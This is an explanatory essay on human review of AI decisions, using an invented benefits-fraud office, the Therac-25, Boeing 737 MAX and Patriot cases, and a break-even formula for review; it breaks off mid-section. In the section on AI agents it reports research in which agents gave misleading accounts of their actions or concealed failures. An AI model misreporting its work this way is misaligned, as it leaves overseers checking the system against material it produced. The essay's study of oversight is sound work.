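# Human review of AI decisions and the knowledge gap between designers and deployers

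## Why a person between the model and the decision guarantees nothing

Human review of AI decisions means having a person check an AI model's output before, while or after it takes effect. Public agencies, hospitals, banks and employers use it, and the EU's AI Act requires it for uses classed as high-risk. When someone worries about a model's mistakes, organisations often reply that the model only recommends and a person makes the final decision. That person usually works for the organisation that uses the model and had no part in building it.

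Suppose a benefits office buys a model that flags claims for possible fraud. The company that built the model is the *designer* (called the "provider" in EU law), and the office that uses it is the *deployer*. The caseworker who sees each flag and can accept or change it is the *reviewer*, whom researchers also call the "operator" or "overseer". Changing or rejecting a flag is an *override*. The decision affects the claimant, whose payments stop if the flag stands.

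The *knowledge gap* is mutual, since the designer and the caseworker can each lack information the other has. The designer knows which old claims the model learned from and, from testing, the model's *error profile*, which is the kinds of claim it gets wrong and how often. The caseworker may see only a flag and a score, but may also know something the designer doesn't, such as that a large local employer files its payroll data late, which makes honest claimants look as if they had hidden income.

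The office can check flags at different points. It can hold every flag until a caseworker has acted on it, so that no payment stops without a human decision. This arrangement, called a *human in the loop*, is what organisations generally mean when they say that a person decides. The office can instead let flags stop payments automatically while a supervisor watches, with the power to reverse a decision or halt the system. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article on how regulation treats these arrangements, describes the supervisor as a human "on" the loop. Or the office can let the system run unsupervised and have an auditor review a sample of closed cases each month.

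The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, considers oversight during operation the most consequential kind because the operator can still intervene before the output takes effect (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). A monthly sample comes too late to help a claimant who missed a rent payment three weeks ago, though it may reveal a pattern that nobody would spot one file at a time. If staff review only flagged claims, they won't find the fraud that the model missed, whenever the review takes place.

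### Unceta's statement and the school canteen

Irene Unceta, who works on data and AI at the Spanish business school Esade, told the magazine *Retina* that having a human between a model's output and the decision "is not a guarantee of anything". She also described a large gap between the people who design models and the people who use them. Both remarks appear in Esade's article *Why AI is only as safe as the people who implement it*. She did her doctoral research at BBVA Data & Analytics, part of a Spanish bank, according to Esade's profile *Irene Unceta*.

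Elsewhere in the article she asks whether people have the training to understand how a model works, why it gives a particular result, and whether that result is correct. A person can understand one of these without the others. For example, a caseworker who knows nothing about how the model works could still tell from a payslip that its flag is wrong.

In March 2023 Chelmer Valley High School in Essex, which has around 1,200 pupils aged 11 to 18, began taking canteen payments by facial recognition, using technology supplied by CRB Cunninghams. This replaced a fingerprint system it had used since 2016. In July 2024 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reprimanded the school. According to the ICO's *Reprimand* (2024), the school had not carried out the legally required assessment of risks to pupils' data before it switched the system on. Until November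 2023 it assumed consent unless a parent opted out, which is not valid consent and bypassed pupils, most of whom were competent to decide for themselves. The school had not consulted parents, pupils or its own data protection officer, whose advice the ICO believed would have revealed many of the problems in advance.

The case is a poor illustration of Unceta's point because it does not show a failed review of outputs. Nothing in the reprimand concerns a wrong match at the till or a member of staff who accepted one. The school was an uninformed buyer that put a system into use without working out what it could do to the people subject to it. Its ignorance also differed from the kind Unceta describes, since it mostly lacked knowledge of its own duties, which it could have got from its own adviser without asking the designer. An uninformed buyer probably does make uninformed reviewers more likely,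 because a deployer that never asked how a system goes wrong has nothing to pass on to its staff, but this is a guess and the canteen case provides no evidence for it.

### The argument in steps

Unceta's remark is short, and the reasoning behind it needs spelling out. It goes something like this:

1. Review protects the person decided about only if the reviewer notices when an output is wrong.
2. To notice, the reviewer needs either knowledge of the model (where it tends to err) or independent knowledge of the case (enough to reach an answer without the model).
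3. Many reviewers have too little of both.

It follows that the presence of a reviewer does not guarantee the correction of wrong outputs.

A caseworker who phones the employer and gets the real payroll figures can overturn a bad flag without knowing anything about the model. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about medicine, where physicians with substantial expertise in a disease may be better at recognizing when a system misdiagnoses it. Knowing the model helps the caseworker choose which flags to check, and in an office without time to check them all, that choice may determine which errors anyone finds.

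Whether many reviewers lack both kinds of knowledge is an empirical question, and the answer surely varies by trade. A radiologist has years of training in reading scans, while a caseworker given a name, a score and two minutes has very little knowledge to apply to a claim.

Reviewers may also fail to use the knowledge they have. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. Sterz and colleagues note that it is especially likely with systems that perform well, because it is then rational to turn one's attention to other tasks. A long run without bad consequences can lead to what psychologists call "learned carelessness". The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment, published in *Radiology*, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI tool. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell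 significantly, whatever their level of experience.

Those radiologists had plenty of independent knowledge of the case, so automation bias is a different failing from ignorance, even though the claimant would see the same result. A caseworker might accept the flag because they have no information to check it against, or because they are biased towards it and don't look at the payslip in the file. Information about the model might remedy the ignorance without changing the bias.

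Unceta says only that a reviewer is no guarantee. People who discuss this argument tend to confuse that with the stronger conclusion that an uninformed reviewer is no safeguard at all, so the office might as well let the model decide by itself.

A single wrong output that gets past a reviewer is enough to show that human review guarantees nothing, so the mammogram experiment alone would support this weak conclusion. It is still worth stating because organisations so often offer "a person makes the final decision" as if it settled the matter.

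To support the strong conclusion, researchers would have to decide the same claims twice, once with the model alone and once with the model plus an uninformed reviewer, and show that the reviewer did not improve the decisions. They would have to measure both the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects (the *catch rate*) and the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes (the *false override rate*). The result would also have to recur in many settings, since a single setting in which uninformed reviewers help would refute the general conclusion.

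A real case resembling the invented office is some evidence against this. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a system called MIDAS to detect fraud. Crootof and colleagues recount that, with no human involvement, the system sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not monitor, charged those who did not reply, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a human had reviewed the case.

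An error rate of 44% with a person in the loop shows that human review does not guarantee a correct decision. That rate is less than half the rate without a person, which suggests but does not prove that reviewers prevent some errors. The cases that reached a human may have differed from the others to begin with, and the figures do not cover what the reviewers knew about the system.

The strong conclusion also depends on what "uninformed" means. It is nearly true of a reviewer who knows nothing about the model or the claim, because that person can only override at random. Real caseworkers usually know something about the claim, so whether the conclusion holds for them depends on how much they know and whether that knowledge is relevant to the errors the model makes.

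### Four conditions for effective oversight

Knowledge is only one of the things a reviewer needs. Sterz and colleagues, a group drawn from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They propose that a person is effective at it if and only if four conditions hold:

- *Causal power*: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives no such power, and neither does a workplace that disregards the person's actions by default.
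- *Epistemic access*: the person has sufficient knowledge of the decision situation, which includes what the system is doing, what the risks are, which interventions exist and what each would bring about.
- *Self-control*: the person can decide on any available course of action and follow through. Severe lack of sleep undermines this, and so does work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests. Someone with a conflicting interest or a prejudice may not.

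Missing knowledge directly prevents only epistemic access. A caseworker who has never heard of an error profile may still have full authority to override, a quiet room to work in and a sincere wish to treat claimants fairly. But if the designer trains a caseworker thoroughly and the office's managers then undo every override that lowers their fraud figures, closing the knowledge gap does nothing for claimants.

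A lack of knowledge can also weaken oversight indirectly. Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers who must file a report after each override may hold back from overriding when they think they could not explain themselves. A caseworker who does not understand a flag is badly placed to explain what is wrong with it. The influence also seems to run the other way, from a lack of choice to a lack of knowledge. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of moral responsibility in oversight, reports that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. The finding concerns how participants felt rather than what they knew, but a reviewer who feels ignorant and uninvolved is unlikely to investigate the file. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the same four conditions,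 adds that motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

Sterz and colleagues write that effectiveness comes in degrees and that how much knowledge is sufficient depends on the context, so a person can be ignorant of some aspects and still know enough. Their "if and only if" should therefore not be read literally, which would make a reviewer without epistemic access ineffective by definition. Their condition also doesn't separate knowledge of the model from knowledge of the case, so a caseworker who has a good file but no idea how the model works might meet it for simple claims and not for complicated ones. The framework gives an office a list of things to check, but Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that in some cases considerable empirical research is still needed on how particular factors, such as training or time pressure, affect the four conditions.

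### The ironies of automation

People worried about human supervision of machines long before today's models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge defines an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect.

She starts with the designer, who may see the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, plus the job of watching the rest. Operators lose skill while they watch, because physical skills deteriorate without use and knowledge of how a plant behaves develops only through working it and seeing the effects. But when the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, and the situation calls for more skill than usual.

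Reviewers also lose attention. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The classic remedy was to make operators keep a log, but she remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Caseworkers who have to tick a box marked "reviewed" will probably also tick it without noticing what they are approving.

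Bainbridge describes a more serious irony, which comes closest to Unceta's point. An organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge writes that this monitor "has been given an impossible task". A computer that follows fully specified rules works faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so the operator cannot check its decisions step by step in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the organisation brought in the computer because human judgement was not adequate, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

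How far this applies to the benefits office depends partly on time, since a plant operator may have seconds while a caseworker can usually wait a day for an employer to ring back. It depends more on why the office bought the model. If the office bought it to find patterns across thousands of claims that no person could see, the caseworker is in the position Bainbridge described and has little to check the flag against. If there were simply too many claims to read, a caseworker who does read one may well judge it better than the model, though the task is still hard and expensive.

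The position looks worse for the newest systems, AI agents, which are programs that carry out many steps on their own, typically with a language model in charge. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's irony to them in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Users approve one request after another and stop paying close attention, a pattern known as approval fatigue. Extended use also weakens the critical thinking that oversight depends on, or in their phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that oversight now falls almost entirely on users, who are instructed by developers and in guidelines to double-check the output but are given almost no means of doing so. This is a position paper, and some of the evidence on agents consists of early findings and users' own accounts.

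Agents can also weaken the reviewer's other resource, independent knowledge of the case. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their actions or concealed their failures. If an agent both raised the flag and compiled the claimant's file, the caseworker would be checking the system against material the system had produced.

### What else the person may be for

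Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons a policymaker might want a human in the loop, of which correcting errors is the most obvious. These errors include plain mistakes, outputs that are sound in general but wrong for a particular person, and bias. A human may also be there to take over or stop the system when it breaks down, to give reasons that the people affected can accept or contest, to respect the dignity of someone who should not have a machine alone decide an important matter, or to answer for the outcome. Other purposes are to show that somebody did something, to slow the system down, to preserve a job, and to connect the system with its users.

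Several of these purposes have nothing to do with accuracy, and Crootof and colleagues observe that a regulator may even pursue one when doing so reduces accuracy. They complain that policymakers rarely specify which purpose they have in mind, so nobody can tell whether adding a person worked. They also warn against the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". People fall into it when they add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses and forget that the combination has weaknesses of its own.

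The argument from ignorance therefore has limits. Review can protect people by correcting errors only if the reviewer notices them, but not everything else on the list depends on this. A caseworker who knows nothing about the model can still listen to a claimant, and some claimants will value that even if the decision stays the same. Delay can also protect people, because a claimant can send in a missing payslip during a week's wait for a signature. But the office cannot honestly keep a caseworker for reasons like these and then cite that caseworker as protection against the model's mistakes.

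Crootof and colleagues cite research by Martin and Waldman, which found that people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. Putting a human in the loop might therefore make a decision look more legitimate even if the human's explanation of it is inaccurate.

Taking the blame is the most awkward purpose for a human reviewer to serve, because it requires no knowledge. Crootof and colleagues borrow M. C. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for this. Like the front of a car in a crash, the nearest human takes the impact and protects the technology and the people who designed, bought and deployed it. They accept that a human in the loop may legitimately bear responsibility if that person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Sterz and colleagues use nearly the same test, holding that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together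 make a person morally responsible. A caseworker who hasn't been told how the model errs and has no other way to check a flag fails both tests, but may still be the only person named on the file when a wrong flag stops a claimant's payments.

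## Finding out what the designers know and the reviewer does not

The first step is to list what the designers know and the caseworkers don't, because caseworkers can't ask for a fact without knowing that it exists. An office that instead tries to "close the knowledge gap" in general will probably buy everyone a short course on AI that doesn't make anyone better at reviewing flags.

### The knowledge list

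For each item, the office writes down the answer (if it has one), who holds that answer, and what error a caseworker would miss without it. Recording the error keeps the list short. A designer knows thousands of facts about its model, such as which programming language its engineers used, but caseworkers don't need a fact if nobody can name an error it would help to catch.

Six items are worth asking about for almost any model. With invented answers, the benefits office's list might look like this:

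| Item | Answer | Who holds it | Error a caseworker would miss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer trained the model to predict | Whether investigators closed a past claim as fraud | Designer | Flags on honest mistakes, which investigators used to record as fraud |
| Where the data came from | Three city offices, 2019 to 2022 | Designer, and the three offices | Wrong flags on seasonal farm workers, who rarely claim in cities |
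| Error profile | Wrong most often about people with several employers | Designer, from its tests | A run of wrong flags that each look plausible alone |
| Assumed conditions of use | Complete payroll records; one claim in ten fraudulent | Designer | Flags that come from a late payroll file |
| What a score means | 80 means "more suspicious than 80% of claims" | Designer | Weak flags that look like an 80% chance of fraud |
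| What changed in the last update | The designer retrained the model in March and lowered the threshold for a flag | Designer, and perhaps the office's IT department | New kinds of wrong flag that past experience doesn't cover |

The first row is easy to skip because everybody calls the product a fraud model. The office wants to know whether this claimant is deceiving it, but no database records that, so the designer used the verdicts of past investigators as a substitute. The investigators reached verdicts only on claims they looked at, and if they spent most of their time on one district, the model has partly learned what claims from that district look like. They may also have filed careless mistakes under the same code as deliberate fraud. A caseworker who knows this will ask whether the claimant could have misread the form.

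How often a model's flags are right depends heavily on the share of claims that are fraudulent. Suppose the model flags 80% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones, both in the designer's tests and at the office. The designer tested it on 1,000 fraudulent claims and 9,000 honest ones. It flagged 800 of the fraudulent claims and 450 of the honest ones, so 64% of its flags were right. At the office, only one claim in a hundred is fraudulent. Out of 10,000 claims, the model flags 80 of the 100 fraudulent ones and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only 14% of its flags are right. A caseworker who has read "64%" in the sales brochure will expect to agree with most flags, when about six in seven are wrong.

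The row on updates is the most likely to become outdated. Someone who has worked with a model for a year has usually learned some of the errors it tends to make. An update can make that knowledge misleading without changing how the screen looks.

### What the office knows and the designer does not

The same sheet needs an opposite column, for things the office knows that would change how the designer builds or tests the model. The late payroll files of a large local employer belong there. So do these, again invented:

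- *Local rules.* The council pays a winter heating grant that claimants need not declare, but it appears in bank data as income. Without this fact the designer will count the resulting flags as correct.
- *Unusual cases.* Foster carers receive irregular allowances from several agencies. There may be forty of them in the district, too few to show up in the designer's test results.
- *How people really do the work.* When a claimant can't remember when a job began, staff type 1 January, because the form rejects a blank. The designer sees a surprising number of people who started work on New Year's Day, and the model may have learned something from them.

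The last kind is the hardest to collect. The written procedure won't mention 1 January, and managers may not know about it, so whoever compiles the list has to sit with the people who enter the data.

Three accidents, all investigated at length, show the harm that can result when operators lack a piece of information. Each had several causes, and the investigators found many failures in each that were unrelated to what the operators knew.

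### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it massively overdosed patients in six known accidents. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs them from lawsuits and regulators' files.

At a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-ray, then quickly corrected it to "e" for electron beam. The radiation machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and its software could miss a correction made in that time. When she started the beam, the machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on its side listed this as a "dose input 2" error, and the centre had no other document that explained it. The screen showed 6 units delivered out of 202, so she pressed the key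 to proceed, as she usually did when the machine paused. The patient, who was due 180 rads, received somewhere between 16,500 and 25,000 and died five months later.

An AECL technician later testified that "dose input 2" meant a dose that was either too high or too low. AECL could have printed that in the manual, but it might not have helped much. An operator who knew it and saw 6 units out of 202 would reasonably have concluded that the dose was too low. She would also have needed to know that an extreme dose could overwhelm the chambers that measured the beam, so that a huge overdose looked like an underdose. The message appeared only after the first burst of radiation, so no explanation could have prevented that burst, but a full one might have stopped her from pressing the key and the centre from treating other patients on the machine that day.

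Her training and experience had misled her. Her instructors had told her of "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. Harmless malfunction messages were routine, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 of one type on some days.

AECL knew less than it claimed. Staff at three hospitals asked whether its machine could have caused an injury, and each time AECL said this was impossible. It told the hospital in Yakima, Washington, that there had apparently been no similar injuries, and according to the Tyler physicist, it told him that it knew of no overexposures. Yet it had investigated an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the previous summer. After that investigation, it changed a switch and told hospitals that its analysis showed safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", but it admitted to the US regulator that it could only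 suspect what had caused the overdose. The Yakima physicist later cited that figure as one reason staff had not believed there had been an overdose.

Each entry on the list therefore needs to record how the designer knows it. An entry reading "Impossible, according to AECL" would have looked complete, but the company's 1983 safety analysis gave no justification for putting the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, and it apparently left out programming errors.

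Hospital staff found the fault. After a second patient in Tyler received a fatal overdose three weeks later, the physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They found that editing the prescription quickly triggered the error. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained how fast he had to type. AECL didn't know how an experienced operator actually enters a prescription, which is the kind of fact that deployers know and designers can lack.

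Much else went wrong. AECL had dropped the hardware safeguards that, on the earlier Therac-20, stopped the same software fault from hurting anyone. On the day of the first overdose in Tyler, the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Canada's regulator had asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions end a treatment completely, but AECL instead cut the number of permitted retries from five to three. Better-informed operators would have been a poor substitute for any of these safeguards.

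### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted in a different position, which affected its stability in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measures the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. In October 2018 a faulty reading set it off more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in similar circumstances in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

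The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, describes what Boeing knew. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing also knew that a warning meant to tell pilots when the two angle sensors disagree did not work on most of the aircraft, but it kept delivering the planes.

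Airline pilots were largely unaware that MCAS existed. In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave it more power to move the tail at low speed. Within hours Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who gave permission didn't learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. On a knowledge list, the row for the last update would have been blank for both the pilots and the regulator, and neither had any reason to suspect that something was missing.

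Boeing had a motive for keeping quiet about MCAS. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, there might be "a greater certification and training impact" if the company presented it as a new function. A benefits office may likewise ask the right questions of a supplier who would rather not answer, so the contract should require answers.

Knowledge also varied within Boeing. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the 2016 redesign but later told the committee's staff that he had not known at the time that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had needed more than ten seconds. The column for who holds an answer should therefore name a person or a document, because a question sent to "the company" may reach someone who doesn't know.

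Lion Air also failed to pass information from one crew to the next. On the day before the crash, the same aircraft flew to Jakarta with the same faulty readings, and MCAS pushed its nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew how to use the cut-out switches to cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. The captain logged several warnings but not the use of the switches, and the next crew took off without that information.

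That flight shows pilots could stop MCAS without having heard of it. They needed to see that the tail was moving by itself and to know which switches would stop it, which is closer to knowledge of the case than to knowledge of the model. But few flights carry an extra pilot, and the crew the next day faced many confusing alarms. Boeing had told airlines about MCAS by the time of the Ethiopian crash, so not knowing it existed can't explain that accident.

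The committee's staff put at least as much blame on other causes. Boeing was under pressure to compete with Airbus. It cut testing hours and didn't analyse how the redesigned MCAS might fail. The FAA delegated much of its oversight to Boeing's own employees. On the Lion Air aircraft, a mechanic had just installed a sensor refurbished by a company whose repair licence the FAA later revoked.

### Patriot and AEGIS

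The Patriot is a US Army air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them, and can fire at them automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on its radar, and it had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist before a battery shot down the F/A-18.

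People in and around the Army had known for two decades that the automatic mode was unsuitable for skies full of aircraft. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an account by an Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. The logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. Early studies found the mode's rules too "brittle" for this, meaning they couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, and the Army told crews in its first guidance not to use the mode. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on the automatic mode. Hawley gave a warning in a 1992 paper. He recalls that a member of the team investigating the 2003 shootings read it and said it had predicted everything.

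But the Army had trained the crews to trust the software, as they would need to under heavy missile attack, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence department. No such attack came. In 30 days Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. The board reckoned that the 60 batteries had millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually. The benefits office has the same problem when it takes a model tested on claims of which one in ten was fraudulent and uses it on claims of which one in a hundred is.

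In this case the missing knowledge was mostly inside the organisation that used the system. The Army's own researcher had the error profile, and training exercises had repeatedly shown that the electronic signal for telling friend from foe worked badly. An office should check its own records before blaming its supplier for everything its caseworkers don't know.

Two accounts of the F/A-18 shooting disagree. Hawley writes that after the Tornado incident, commanders kept launchers on standby so they could take a second look before firing. When the system reported a missile, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Center for Naval Analyses report in which the system recommended firing and the operator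 approved without independent scrutiny. A knowledge list might have helped the officer in Hawley's account, who didn't know or had forgotten what mode the machine was in. It probably wouldn't have helped an operator who left the decision to the machine.

Equipment also failed. Brookings reports that the Tornado's friend-or-foe signal did not get through, and that the crew of the battery that shot it down had a narrower picture of the sky because their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, the Army Research Laboratory blamed both crews who misused the automation and developers who had automated functions without considering how this would affect human performance. The Army has since restricted Patriot crews to manual mode against aircraft.

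*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Patriot with AEGIS, the US Navy's ship-based air defence system. Both can identify targets and fire without human input, but the Army and Navy used them differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. On AEGIS ships, several qualified sailors work on identifying a radar track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. The Navy also gave these sailors part of the system's error profile, by warning them in a 1991 training manual that the friend-or-foe equipment might be malfunctioning.

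Teaching people to doubt a machine can also lead them to reject correct output. The Navy had taught its sailors to doubt AEGIS, and in 1988 the AEGIS cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues report that AEGIS had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the same time, reported a military aircraft that was descending. Similarly, a caseworker in the benefits office might hear so much about wrong flags that she clears a real fraud.

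The disasters show that a reviewer needs to know both when a system is reliable and when it isn't. A general warning against trusting the system covers only the second. A handful of disasters in different wars isn't enough evidence to tell which service had the safer policy.

### What carries over to machine learning

None of these systems used machine learning. Engineers wrote their rules by hand, and a single programmer wrote the Therac-25's software. The accidents are also a biased sample, because investigators study disasters and not the many days on which uninformed operators coped. The benefits office therefore can't use them to estimate how likely it is to come to harm.

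Nobody explained the error code, the manual omitted an update, and the Army moved a set of rules from one environment to another. Knowledge can go missing in these ways with any software, because none of them depends on how the software arrives at its output. A designer can retrain a fraud model and forget to tell the office that uses it, just as Boeing left pilots uninformed.

Faults are harder to trace in a model that has learned its behaviour from data than in conventional code. Once Hager could reproduce Malfunction 54, AECL could trace it to particular routines in the code and describe them to the regulator. A learned model may contain no such routine, so its designer may be able to reproduce an error without being able to explain it.

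### What the designers do not know either

One objection to asking the designers at all is that, if they don't understand modern models themselves, they have little to hand over and the office will be looking for answers that don't exist.

There is some evidence for the premise. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave some of its own staff a model trained to work on long tasks. Their use revealed failures that the company's tests before deployment had missed, which showed that its error profile for the model was incomplete. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and added monitoring before restoring limited use.

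A designer can also know that a model errs without knowing why. Suppose the company that sold the office its fraud model finds that the March version wrongly flags people with several employers twice as often as the previous version did, but its engineers can't find the cause.

The objection would then be right about causes, but most of the list covers other things. The company can still tell the office which claimants the problem affects, by roughly how much, and that it got worse with the update. That fills in much of two rows, the error profile and the last update, and a caseworker could immediately start checking those claims more closely. Without knowing the cause, the company can't predict where else the new version might do worse. Its tests cover only the groups it thought to compare, which may not include the office's foster carers.

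The designer of a fraud model will often do better than OpenAI, which was dealing with a model that works on long, open-ended problems. Many fraud models are small enough for the designer to work out which facts in a claim raised the score. This advantage disappears if the supplier has built its product on another company's language model. The supplier is then a deployer itself, and may know no more than the office does about where the training data came from.

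Most of the items a designer can hand over are its own decisions: what the model should predict, which data to use, what conditions to assume, how to calculate the score and what to change in the last update. The designer knows these things even if it doesn't understand the resulting model, so "we don't fully understand neural networks" is no excuse for leaving those rows blank.

The designer learned the model's error profile by testing, so it can share only what its tests found. It knows what an update contains, but it knows the update's effects only as far as it has tested them. Nobody knows how often the model is wrong about this office's claimants until someone tests it on the office's own claims. The designer can't do that alone because it doesn't know about the heating grant or the foster carers.

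Nobody can answer some questions, such as why a complex model made a particular error, what it will do in situations unlike any yet tried, or how much fraud there is among claims that neither the model nor an investigator ever picked out. The office should write "nobody" in the column for who holds the answer, rather than leave it blank, so that the caseworker knows that the question wasn't overlooked, that no document will help, and that they can only check the claim itself.

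## Working out whether review will improve the decisions

Human review can leave an office with more wrong decisions than the model would have made alone, because even a caseworker who knows the model well will sometimes clear a real fraud or suspect an honest claimant. Whether it does depends on how often the model is wrong, how many of its errors the reviewer corrects, and how many of its correct outputs the reviewer overrides.

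### The break-even test

This example assumes that a decision has two possible answers, such as "fraud" and "no fraud", one of which is right, and that the reviewer sees every output. The model's error rate is *e*, the reviewer's catch rate is *d* and the false override rate is *f*.

After the review, some of the wrong decisions are model errors that the reviewer missed, which make up *e* × (1 − *d*) of all claims. The others are right outputs that the reviewer changed, which make up (1 − *e*) × *f*. Together they give:

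final error rate = *e* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Without review the error rate would be *e*. Review therefore helps only if the share of claims it corrects, *e* × *d*, is larger than the share it spoils, (1 − *e*) × *f*. Dividing both by *e* × *f* gives the test:

*d* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

The right-hand side is the number of right outputs for each wrong one. If the model is wrong one time in ten, that number is nine, so the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one.

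Someone who overrides at random changes right and wrong outputs at the same rate, so *d* / *f* is 1. That helps only if the model is wrong more than half the time. Few offices would knowingly use such a model, but Michigan's MIDAS system was wrong in 93% of the fraud findings that no human had reviewed. Overturning a random half of those findings would have corrected far more errors than it introduced.

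### A thousand claims

Suppose the benefits office's model decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong. A hasty caseworker corrects 30% of the wrong decisions and wrongly changes 5% of the 900 right ones. This fixes 30 errors but adds 45, so the office ends up with 115. A careful caseworker who corrects 60% of the wrong decisions and wrongly changes 3% of the right ones fixes 60 errors and adds 27, which brings the total down to 67.

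Now suppose the designer improves the model until it gets only 20 claims in 1,000 wrong. If the careful caseworker works as before, the office ends up with about 37 errors. Review adds errors here because there are 49 right outputs for each wrong one, and this caseworker is only 20 times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one.

| Model's errors | Reviewer | Claims reviewed | Errors corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Errors at the end |
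|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Hasty | All 1,000 | 30 | 45 | 115 |
| 100 | Careful | All 1,000 | 60 | 27 | 67 |
| 20 | Careful | All 1,000 | 12 | 29 | 37 |
| 20 | Careful | 100 that the designers point to | 9 | 3 | 14 |

The last row shows how an error profile helps target review. The designers know from their tests that the model does badly on people with several employers, and 15 of the 20 errors are among 100 such claims. If the careful caseworker reviews only those claims, the final decisions will contain about 14 errors: 6 that the caseworker missed, about 3 that the caseworker introduced, and 5 among the 900 unreviewed claims. Reviewing those 900 as well would correct 3 errors and add about 27.

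Knowing where the errors lie can therefore matter more than reviewing everything or having a skilled reviewer. Within that group of 100, even the hasty caseworker corrects about as many errors as they introduce. At ten minutes a claim, reviewing the 100 takes about 17 hours, compared with about 167 hours for all 1,000.

The weakness of this plan is that nobody looks for 5 of the errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of US food benefits, compares reviewers who check only the cases an AI system flags with reviewers who also check other cases in the ordinary way. When the simulated reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors they were shown, 17 jurisdictions reached the target with flagged cases alone and 24 with both kinds of review. When they corrected all of those errors, the numbers rose only to 21 and 27.

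### Flagged and unflagged claims

The *e* in the test is the error rate among the outputs that the reviewer sees, which can be very different from the model's overall error rate. In the earlier example of the office where one claim in a hundred is fraudulent, the model flags 80 fraudulent claims and 495 honest ones out of 10,000.

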